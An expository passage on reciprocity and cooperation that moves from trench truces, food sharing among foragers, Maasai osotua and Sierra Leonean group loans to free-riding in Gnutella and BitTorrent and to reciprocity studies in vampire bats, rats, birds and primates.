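A more serious difficulty is that truces existed only about a quarter of the time, as Ashworth estimated, and lasted from a few minutes to several months. Units also faced each other repeatedly when there was no truce, so repetition alone cannot explain why truces occurred. Ashworth found that they occurred overwhelmingly between ordinary units, while elite units had different attitudes and incentives. Some truces also broke down for reasons unrelated to raids, such as tunnelling under the enemy's trenches.

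Northcott and Alexandrova conclude that Ashworth's history explains the truces and that the prisoner's dilemma adds nothing to it, because the soldiers already understood that restraint depended on reciprocity. The soldiers' understanding counts against crediting the model with a discovery, but it is good evidence that reciprocity motivated them. Observers rarely have such direct statements from people about why they cooperated. The truces are much weaker evidence for tit for tat in particular.

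### Why hunters give away meat

Hunters seldom leave written accounts of their reasoning, so anthropologists have to infer their motives for sharing food from who gives what to whom. Besides repayment and help to kin, one possible explanation is tolerated taking, in which the owner gives up food because defending it isn't worth the trouble. Suppose a hunter brings home 50 kg of meat, and his family can eat only 10 kg before it spoils. The other 40 kg is worth little to him but a great deal to hungry neighbours, so they will argue or fight harder for it than he will.

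These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Who should receive food | If a healthy family stops giving |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment | Families that have given food | Others give it less |
| Help to kin | Relatives, especially those in need | Relatives may continue to give |
| Tolerated taking | Anyone who wants the surplus enough to press for it | It still gets a share of others' surplus |

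Researchers record gifts over weeks or months and ask whether a family gives more to those from whom it receives more. They compare pairs of families that are equally closely related and live equally far apart. Otherwise, two brothers who live next door to each other could look like reciprocators because each helps his closest relative. Researchers also check whether the hunter controls who gets the meat, because he can't use it to reward anyone if others divide it.

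In 2010 the anthropologist David Nolin reported a study of food sharing in Lamalera, an Indonesian village whose people fish and hunt whales. Members of all 317 households named the households they had most often given food to in the previous season and those they had most often received it from. A household was much more likely to give food to one that gave food to it, even after Nolin allowed for kinship and distance. Kinship and living nearby also made sharing more likely, and households reciprocated most with close relatives and neighbours. Kinship may therefore help people choose exchange partners as well as give them a reason to help without repayment.

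Adrian Jaeggi and Michael Gurven combined results on food sharing from 32 populations of humans and other primates in 2013. The correlation between giving and receiving was 0.20 by their most cautious measure and 0.48 by their least cautious, or 4% to 23% of the variation in giving. Reciprocity mattered about as much as kinship and tolerated taking did, so none of the three is enough to explain food sharing on its own.

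The best hunters often give away much more than they get back, so balanced exchange may be the wrong thing to look for. In a 2000 study of the Ache, who forage and farm in Paraguay, Gurven and three co-authors found a possible return for this generosity. When people fell ill or were injured, those who had produced and shared more than average received more food, and from more people, than those who had produced and shared less. Generosity among the Ache thus seems to have worked partly as insurance against the banker's paradox.

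The study doesn't show whether donors were repaying past gifts, rewarding a good reputation or protecting a productive hunter who would soon be useful again. A correlation in any of these societies also can't show what would happen if a family stopped sharing. An anthropologist could test this by persuading a family to keep its meat for a year, but the request would be hard to justify.

### Giving without a debt

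Some Maasai herders in East Africa have a relationship called *osotua*, which also means umbilical cord. Partners in it aren't supposed to keep account of what they give each other. According to the anthropologist Lee Cronk, herders ask an osotua partner for livestock only if they are in real need, and only for as much as they need. The partner gives what they ask for if he can do so without endangering his own family. The gift creates no debt, and the Maasai distinguish it from a loan.

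The difference matters when bad luck strikes the same person twice. Suppose two families each need 50 cattle to live on. After a drought, one has 30 and the other has 80. The second gives the first 20, which leaves them with 50 and 60. The next year, disease reduces the first herd to 40, while the second grows to 65. Under osotua, the second family gives another 10, and both still have enough. If the second family kept accounts instead, it might refuse because the first already owed it 20 cattle. The first family could then lose its livelihood while the second had 15 more cattle than it needed.

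Athena Aktipis, Cronk and Rolando de Aguiar simulated pairs of herds in 2011 and found that the herds survived longer when their owners followed osotua rules than when the owners did not exchange livestock. In a later simulation, giving according to need also kept herds alive longer than keeping accounts did when disasters were frequent and unpredictable. Giving according to need works best if disasters strike the two herds at different times, because neither partner can help the other if one drought ruins both herds.

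Osotua is like the communal relationships that psychologists have studied among friends, but with much more at stake. Whether it counts as reciprocity depends on how long a period you consider. A herder who gives cattle isn't repaid for that particular gift, but he can expect help if he ever needs it. He may give more over his lifetime than he receives, just as most people pay more for fire insurance than they ever claim.

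Someone could exploit osotua by pretending to be in need or too poor to help. Cattle are hard to hide, so this is more difficult than lying about money. The simulations show why honest partners benefit from osotua, but they don't show how the Maasai keep partners honest, because the simulated herders followed the rules.

Cronk tested how the idea of osotua affects people's choices by having Maasai men play a trust game, in which an investor sends money to a partner, who decides how much to return. When Cronk described it as an osotua game, investors sent less and expected less back, and partners returned less. These results fit a rule of asking for and giving only what someone needs, since nobody in the game was in need. They would be surprising if osotua simply made people more generous.

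### Borrowers who answer for each other

Small lenders in poor countries often make a group of borrowers jointly responsible for a loan. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, *Nature*, 2026) followed 1,589 such groups in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Borrowers chose their own groups, which averaged 4.4 members, but could not join with their parents, children, siblings or spouses. Each member received an equal share of the loan, worth about $47 to $523, and had to make monthly repayments that typically took a quarter of their expected profits.

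If a group failed to repay in full, all its members lost access to further loans. The lender acted much like a grim-trigger player towards the group. Suppose five members each owe $20 a month. If Dan pays nothing, the other four can pay $25 each. If keeping access to credit is worth more than $5 a month to each of them, they do better to cover for him than to let the group fail, so Dan can exploit them. But if they disagree about who should pay the extra, the group may fall short, and those who paid will have wasted their money.

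Sabin and colleagues measured cooperation by the share of each month's payment that arrived within 30 days. Because a group might be willing to pay but short of cash, they also measured how soon it paid anything. A group scored 100% on this second measure if it paid any amount on time, and 50% if its first payment was 15 days late.

Both measures fell over the course of a loan and recovered when the next one began. The figures below are average changes in percentage points among groups that went on to another loan:

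| | From one payment to the next | From the end of one loan to the start of the next |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of the payment made within 30 days** | −0.64 | +4.24 |
| **Promptness of the first payment** | −0.97 | +2.87 |

The recovery at each restart grew larger over the years, but the decline that followed became faster. The same pattern appeared in the 197 groups that took five loans, so it was not simply due to bad groups dropping out. Those groups were still at risk of failing after repaying several loans.

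In 73 interviews covering 35 groups, borrowers and staff reported that someone had paid less than their share at some point in 91.4% of the groups. In 62.9% of groups, members missed a payment and later contributed again, while in 17.1% someone stopped paying and never resumed. Defections spread from one member to the next in 8.6% of groups, and in 2.9% everyone eventually stopped. These shortfalls often didn't show in the group's total payment because other members had made up the difference.

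Borrowers gave many reasons for paying their own share, including wanting another loan, fear of embarrassment and loyalty to the group. When they paid for someone else, they nearly always cited loyalty or obligation. A group with a freeloader therefore depends on fewer motives than one in which everyone pays.

Sabin and colleagues think that motivation wore off. Borrowers spoke of becoming relaxed, lethargic or tired of paying. If they had been learning that they could gain by freeloading, a new loan should not have made them cooperate again. A calculating borrower also has little reason to pay for several months and then stop, because this loses both the money already paid and the chance of another loan. Poverty seems an incomplete explanation too, since groups had to keep some of the loan as emergency savings, and groups that defaulted rarely used those savings.

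Before each new loan, staff reminded members of their responsibilities, and the researchers give these reminders much of the credit for the recovery. But members also received new money at that point, after a break averaging almost 25 days since their last payment. Some groups had also removed a member who didn't pay, although 81% stayed the same size. To isolate the effect of the reminder, the lender would have to remind randomly chosen groups in the middle of a loan.

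Knowing one another well helps a group only up to a point, because repeated dealings can protect freeloaders as well as restrain them. Sabin and Reed-Tsochas (2020), in *Able but Unwilling to Enforce*, analysed 5,582 repayments by 1,884 borrowers in Sierra Leone. Repayment was better in closer-knit groups because members were more able to put pressure on each other. But it was worse again in the most closely knit groups because members were unwilling to punish their friends.

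### Gnutella and its silent majority

People who share files over the internet usually have no such ties. Gnutella, a network launched in 2000, let users search one another's computers and copy music and other files. Offering files used some of a user's bandwidth and brought nothing in return. The network also hid who had sent a search request, so users could not favour those who shared.

For *Free riding on Gnutella*, Adar and Huberman (2000) monitored the file-sharing network for 24 hours. Of the 33,335 computers in their main count, 66% shared no files, and the top 1% offered 37% of all the files. Of those that did share, 63% never answered a request, probably because they had nothing other people wanted. Freeloading was about equally common in every part of the internet they examined, including among users with faster connections. But they could not see who downloaded what, so some people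 who shared nothing may also have taken little.

They warned that the network might collapse as requests overwhelmed the few generous users. *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) found that its performance was getting worse. But *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* describes models in which such networks work well despite heavy freeloading. Copying a song doesn't use it up, so a few people can supply many others as long as their connections can carry the traffic. File sharing can therefore withstand more freeloading than meat sharing can.

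### How BitTorrent rewards uploading

The programmer Bram Cohen designed BitTorrent, released in 2001, so that people would have a reason to upload while they were downloading. It divides a file into many pieces. Users who want the same file connect to one another and swap the pieces they have. In a 2003 paper, Cohen described how each user's program decides whom to supply:

1. Every ten seconds, compare how fast each connected user has recently been sending data.
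2. Upload to the few who have sent it fastest, and refuse the rest.
3. Also upload to one user chosen regardless of what they have sent, and move this trial slot to another user every 30 seconds.

File sharers need very little memory to reciprocate, because a favour counts for only about 20 seconds. They also exchange pieces of the same file, so they don't need to compare different kinds of help.

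The trial slot lets users start trading with people who have sent them nothing. If users supplied only those who had already sent them something, newcomers would be shut out forever because they have no pieces to offer, and two established users who had never supplied each other would never start. Suppose Ana gives Ben a trial. Once Ben has a piece that she lacks, he can upload to her. If he is faster than one of her regular partners, she moves him into a regular slot, and they continue to trade. If he sends nothing, she gives the trial to someone else after 30 seconds. Cohen compared giving a trial to cooperating on the first move of a prisoner's dilemma.

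People who already have the whole file can't benefit from further trading. Those who stay connected upload to others without getting anything back, so BitTorrent still depends partly on the kind of generosity that Gnutella needed.

### BitThief and BitTyrant

People who never intend to upload can also benefit from trial slots. In 2006 Thomas Locher and three co-authors showed this with BitThief, a program that downloaded whole files without uploading any of their contents, mainly by connecting to as many users as possible. If each user has one trial slot and 40 others waiting for it, a program connected to 40 such users will hold one slot at any time, on average, while a program connected to 400 will hold ten. Like a freeloader who keeps changing names, BitThief can always find someone who has not yet learned to refuse it.

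BitThief downloaded files quickly in tests and sometimes finished before the official program did. It could get complete files even when it took pieces only from people who were still downloading them. Reciprocity therefore failed to keep out a determined freeloader, but the system kept working because most people used programs that uploaded.

BitTyrant, which Michael Piatek and four co-authors presented in 2007, uploaded only as much as it had to. Suppose Ben sends 100 kilobytes a second to each of his three best partners, and the third-best sends him 20. Ana can take that partner's place by sending 21. If she sends 80, she still gets 100 back, so the extra 59 is wasted. The standard program divided its upload capacity equally among its chosen partners, so users with fast connections often gave much more than they needed to.

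BitTyrant estimated the least it could send each user and still receive data in return. It raised this estimate by 20% if the user stopped reciprocating and lowered it by 10% if the user had reciprocated three times in a row. It then used its upload capacity on the users who sent back the most for each unit they received. On real networks, this made downloads a median of 70% faster for a user who could upload one megabit a second.

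In Trivers's terms, BitThief was a gross cheater and BitTyrant a subtle one, because BitTyrant's partners still gained from dealing with it, though less than they would have from an ordinary user. Piatek and colleagues also found that average performance could fall if everyone used such a strategy, because fast users would no longer give away the surplus that slower ones relied on.

BitTyrant could do this because BitTorrent's rule isn't really tit for tat. Ben ranks Ana against his other partners and gives everyone in the top few the same reward, even if some send more than others. Dave Levin and three co-authors described this as an auction in 2008 and proposed that Ben instead divide his uploads in proportion to what each partner sends. If Ana sends 20 of the 100 kilobytes he receives each second, she gets 20% of what he uploads, and she gets less if she sends less. Ben still has to give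 newcomers something before they can send him anything, so this rule would not stop a program like BitThief from collecting free trials.

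## Studies of reciprocity in other animals

Studies of other animals can test whether reciprocity can evolve without language or moral teaching. Children learn from adults that they should return favours, and BitTorrent users reciprocate because a programmer wrote the rule into their software, but other animals can't write contracts or explain fairness to their young. Researchers can also run experiments on animals that they couldn't run on people, such as keeping one hungry for a day to see which others feed it.

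### Blood sharing among vampire bats

Common vampire bats live on blood and can starve after two or three days without it. Denault and McFarlane (1995), in *Reciprocal Altruism Between Male Vampire Bats, Desmodus Rotundus*, report that about 8% of adults fail to feed on any given night. If each night's failures were independent of the last, a bat would go hungry two nights in a row about 0.08 × 0.08 × 365 = 2.3 times a year. A bat that has fed well can save a hungry roostmate by regurgitating some of its meal.

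Wilkinson (1984), in *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat*, concluded that food sharing depended equally on how closely two bats were related and on their opportunities to repay each other. The study became a textbook example of animal reciprocity, but it contained few cases of unrelated bats feeding each other. *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* (Carter and Wilkinson, 2013) reports that 70% of the 110 donations in the wild were from mothers to their pups. The researchers knew both the kinship and the roosting habits of the bats in 21 of the other donations, and only one of those 21 was between unrelated bats.

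The clearest evidence of repayment came from nine captive bats, nearly all unrelated. Wilkinson kept one bat hungry each night and then returned it to the others. On six occasions, an unrelated bat could have fed a hungry bat that had fed it before, and on four of them it did. That was more often than expected by chance, but six occasions is a very small sample.

Carter and Wilkinson later ran a much larger experiment, recording 204 donations to 20 hungry bats over two years. They estimated the size of each donation from how long one bat licked the other's mouth, which correlated closely with the weight the hungry bat gained. The best predictor of how much bat A gave bat B was how much B gave A. Kinship had no detectable effect once they allowed for other factors. But these bats had all lived together for years, and in the wild, bats favoured relatives even after Wilkinson accounted for how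 often they roosted together.

The captive bats did not play tit for tat. A hungry bat received food from four others on average, and the size of a donation correlated only weakly (0.28) with the amount the donor had last received from that bat. Giving and receiving matched better over the whole study than from one trial to the next.

Having several donors protects a bat when one is unavailable. Carter and Wilkinson (2015), in *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats*, found that hungry females got less food when the researchers kept away a past donor than when they kept away a control bat. But females that had fed more non-relatives in earlier years had more donors and received more food during the experiment. Feeding non-relatives may therefore work as insurance, as generosity seems to among the Ache.

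### How strangers begin to share

A vampire bat that feeds a stranger may lose a valuable meal to a freeloader. Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020), in *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, tested whether bats reduce this risk by starting with grooming, which takes less from the giver. They caught adult females at two distant sites in Panama, introduced them to one another and tracked their grooming and food sharing over 15 months.

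New grooming relationships formed in 52% of the possible pairs, but new food-sharing relationships in only 11%. Before one bat first fed another, the recipient had groomed the donor more and more often. After that first donation, the grooming stopped increasing. Thirteen pairs of former strangers fed each other, compared with about five expected if bats had chosen new recipients at random.

Biologists call this gradual approach "raising the stakes". Suppose a bat uses 1 unit of energy to groom a stranger and gives up 10 to feed it, and half of all strangers never return anything. A bat that starts by feeding strangers loses an average of 5 units per stranger to freeloaders, while one that starts by grooming them loses 0.5.

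Early friendliness between vampire bats seems to matter little to whether they later cooperate. Carter, Ripperger and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term cooperative relationships among vampire bats are not strongly predicted*, found that friendliness in the first six hours did not clearly predict which bats would groom or feed each other over the next ten months. They could compare only 26 pairs, but a second study, which used sensors to track contact among 20 bats, also found that early contact poorly predicted later grooming.

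### Rats that pull food for each other

Claudia Rutte and Michael Taborsky trained Norway rats to pull a tray that brought food to a rat in the next compartment but gave the puller nothing. Carter (2014), in *The Reciprocity Controversy*, reports that rats pulled 20% more often after receiving help from unfamiliar rats, and a further 51% more often if their current partner had helped them. Schweinfurth and Call (2019), in *Reciprocity*, put this second difference at just over 20%, so its size is uncertain, but both reviews conclude that rats favour the individual that helped them.

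In a later experiment, rats did not repay a partner that had only been present when they received food, which suggests that being well fed does not by itself make them more generous. *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* reports that male rats help only those that have helped them, while females also become more helpful to other rats.

Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky (2021), in *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners*, tested whether rats could keep track of several partners. Each of 24 females met four unfamiliar rats on consecutive days, for seven minutes each:

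| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First treatment** | helper | helper | helper | non-helper |
| **Second treatment** | non-helper | non-helper | non-helper | helper |

On the fifth day, the rat could pull food for one of the four partners. Of the 24 rats, 21 gave more to a former helper than to a former non-helper. If they had gone by their latest experience, they would have given little in the first treatment and a lot in the second, whichever partner they met. They typically began pulling after 7 seconds for a helper and 107 seconds for a non-helper. Whether they had met the partner one day or four days earlier made no detectable difference, although only six rats were tested at each interval.

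The helpers were the rats that had pulled most often in training, and the non-helpers were those that had pulled least, so the two groups may have differed in other ways on the fifth day, such as how eagerly they approached the food. All the rats had also had 14 training sessions in which partners swapped roles, so the experiment is better evidence of what rats can learn to do than of what they do in a wild colony.

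### Whether reciprocity is too hard for most animals

In 2004 the psychologists Jeffrey Stevens and Marc Hauser argued that reciprocity is rare outside humans because it takes abilities that few animals have. An animal must remember what each partner did, judge how much the help was worth and wait for repayment. Stevens and Duque (2016), in *The psychology of reciprocal altruism*, review evidence that all three are difficult. Even people make many mistakes when remembering what ten partners did. Many species struggle to tell large quantities apart, and animals offered a small reward now or a larger one later usually wait only seconds or minutes. When experimenters induced blue jays to be more patient, the birds cooperated reliably with a partner that reciprocated.

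Carter replies that reciprocity seems rare mainly because biologists narrowed its meaning. Trivers had described it broadly, but after Axelrod and Hamilton's 1981 paper, many researchers looked for tit for tat, with exact scorekeeping and prompt repayment between two partners, a standard most human friendships would not meet. Carter instead defines reciprocity as any help that depends on what the helper has received or can expect in return. By this definition, even plants reciprocate when they cut off resources to root bacteria that supply them with nothing.

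Carter also doubts that artificial tasks reveal what animals can do in nature. Some birds can remember thousands of places where they have stored food for months, so natural selection can produce an excellent memory for a particular purpose. A jay that pecks keys for food may not be using the abilities it uses with other jays.

Reciprocity can also work without retaliation against a single partner. In one experiment, researchers enabled a low-ranking female vervet monkey to open a food container for her group. The others immediately groomed her much more, relative to how much she groomed them. When a second female could also open a container, this ratio fell by about half for the first. The monkeys seem to have adjusted their grooming to what each female could offer and how easily they could replace her.

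Experiments with pied flycatchers, small birds that mob owls near their nests, tested more directly whether help depends on earlier help. Researchers placed a model owl by one pair's nest. One neighbouring pair joined the mob, but the other couldn't because the researchers had captured it. Owls later appeared at both neighbours' nests. In 30 of 32 trials, the first pair helped the neighbours that had joined the mob, and it never helped the pair that had been captured.

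Pairs nesting 20–24 metres apart always helped their neighbours, whatever those neighbours had done before, probably because a nearby owl threatened their own nest too. At 69–84 metres, they helped only those that had helped them. They also seemed to consider whether a neighbour had been able to help. If the researchers removed a pair but played its calls, so that it seemed present but unwilling, its neighbours later helped it in only 2 of 20 cases, compared with 20 of 21 when the pair had plainly been absent.

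*Game theory in biology* points out that birds that join a mob late face less danger and benefit from driving the predator away, so they may gain even if no one repays them. Birds of other species often join in. These benefits could explain much mobbing, but they don't easily explain why flycatchers treated absent neighbours so differently from apparently unwilling ones.

Much of this dispute is about words, since Carter and his opponents could agree about what an animal did and still disagree about whether to call it reciprocity. But they also disagree about how much thought reciprocity requires. *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* reports that many species repay past help, but that researchers have documented only humans helping to receive something later. The limits that Stevens and Hauser describe may therefore restrict animals' ability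 to plan for repayment more than their ability to repay.

### A feeling instead of a list of favours

The primatologists Gabriele Schino and Filippo Aureli proposed that animals can reciprocate through "emotional bookkeeping". Each favour makes an animal like its partner a little more, and it then prefers to help the partners it likes best. It doesn't have to remember individual favours or expect anything in return. It also doesn't have to work out how much grooming a piece of food is worth, because both affect the same feeling.

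Suppose an animal scores its liking for each partner from 0 to 1. After each meeting, the new score is 90% of the old one, plus 0.1 if the partner helped. An old friend that has always helped has a score near 1, which falls to about 0.9 after one refusal. A stranger starts at 0 and rises to 0.1 after one favour. The animal still prefers its old friend, whereas a tit-for-tat player would refuse the friend and help the stranger.

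Berra (2014), in *An evolutionary Ockham's razor to reciprocity*, collects evidence from primates that fits this idea. Japanese macaques mostly groom and support those that groom and support them most. Yet in a year of observation, researchers never saw related macaques support each other in a fight immediately after grooming. Across 22 primate species, females groomed most those that groomed them most, even after researchers allowed for kinship.

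To tell emotional bookkeeping from counting, researchers can look for the following differences. The last column describes a simpler rule, in which an animal goes only by its impression from the last meeting:

| | Exact counting | Lasting feeling | Last impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When help evens out** | Soon | Over months or years | At the next meeting, if at all |
| **How closely amounts match** | Closely | Roughly, over a long period | Roughly or not at all |
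| **After one refusal by an old friend** | Help falls by what the friend owes | Help hardly changes | Help falls sharply |

In their review, Schweinfurth and Call conclude that vampire bats rely on lasting feelings toward a partner, while rats rely on their last impression of it. Rats don't seem to form bonds even after living together for a year and a half. Schweinfurth and Call found that rats did not match the amounts they received, but Kettler and colleagues later found that rats gave more to helpers that had given them more. Rats could do this without counting, since an impression could vary in strength.

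Capuchin monkeys may share food based on both a partner's recent sharing and the strength of their relationship. In pairs, they shared more food with a partner that had recently shared with them. When they could choose between two partners, the strength of the relationship predicted their sharing better than the partner's recent sharing did.

A balance of favours over several years is by itself weak evidence for emotional bookkeeping, because an animal that counted accurately and had a long memory could achieve it too. A stronger test would alter how animals feel about their partners while keeping their past exchanges the same. Carter and Wilkinson suggest altering the hormones involved in bonding. If this changed whom bats fed, the change would be hard to explain by counting.

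### What correlated giving can hide

Two animals may help each other equally without either responding to the other's help. If A and B spend most of their time together, each has more chances to groom the other than to groom C. Carter, Farine and colleagues checked for this by housing some of the unfamiliar bats in small cages, where all of them were close together. Grooming predicted later food donations even more strongly there than in the large cage, so differences in proximity could not have produced the link.

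But proximity can also help create a relationship. *Forced proximity promotes the formation of enduring cooperative relationships in vampire bats* reports that unfamiliar bats confined together for a week increased their grooming more than other pairs did over the next nine weeks, when they were free to avoid each other.

Rank can produce a similar pattern. The biologist Tim Clutton-Brock suggested that an animal may groom a dominant one until the dominant animal gets used to its company, and that being nearby then protects the groomer from competitors. The dominant animal isn't necessarily repaying the grooming.

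Two animals may also benefit from each other's survival. A vampire bat might gain from feeding a roostmate that helps keep its pups warm, even if the roostmate never gives it blood. Biologists call this pseudo-reciprocity, because the return is a by-product of what the recipient would do anyway. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* acknowledges this possibility for superb starlings, African birds that help raise one another's chicks. According to *Latest paper* (2025), a post by one of the study's authors, 20 years of observations showed that both related and unrelated starlings swapped breeder and helper roles. But a starling that helps may also gain a future mate or breeding position, and observation alone can't easily separate these benefits from repayment.

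The most direct test of reciprocity would be to stop one animal from repaying its usual partner and see whether the partner then gives it less help. Carter and Wilkinson called for this test in vampire bats in 2013. In 2020, Carter, Farine and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet clearly shown that help depends on past help in any animal with stable long-term bonds.

Some biologists also want proof that helping reduces the helper's reproductive success at the time. Carter considers such proof nearly impossible to get, because a helpful act that evolved through reciprocity should raise lifetime success on average. Researchers can weigh a bat before and after it gives blood, but a wild vampire bat can live for 16 years. To find out whether one donation was worthwhile, they would need to know how many surviving young the bat would have had if it had refused.
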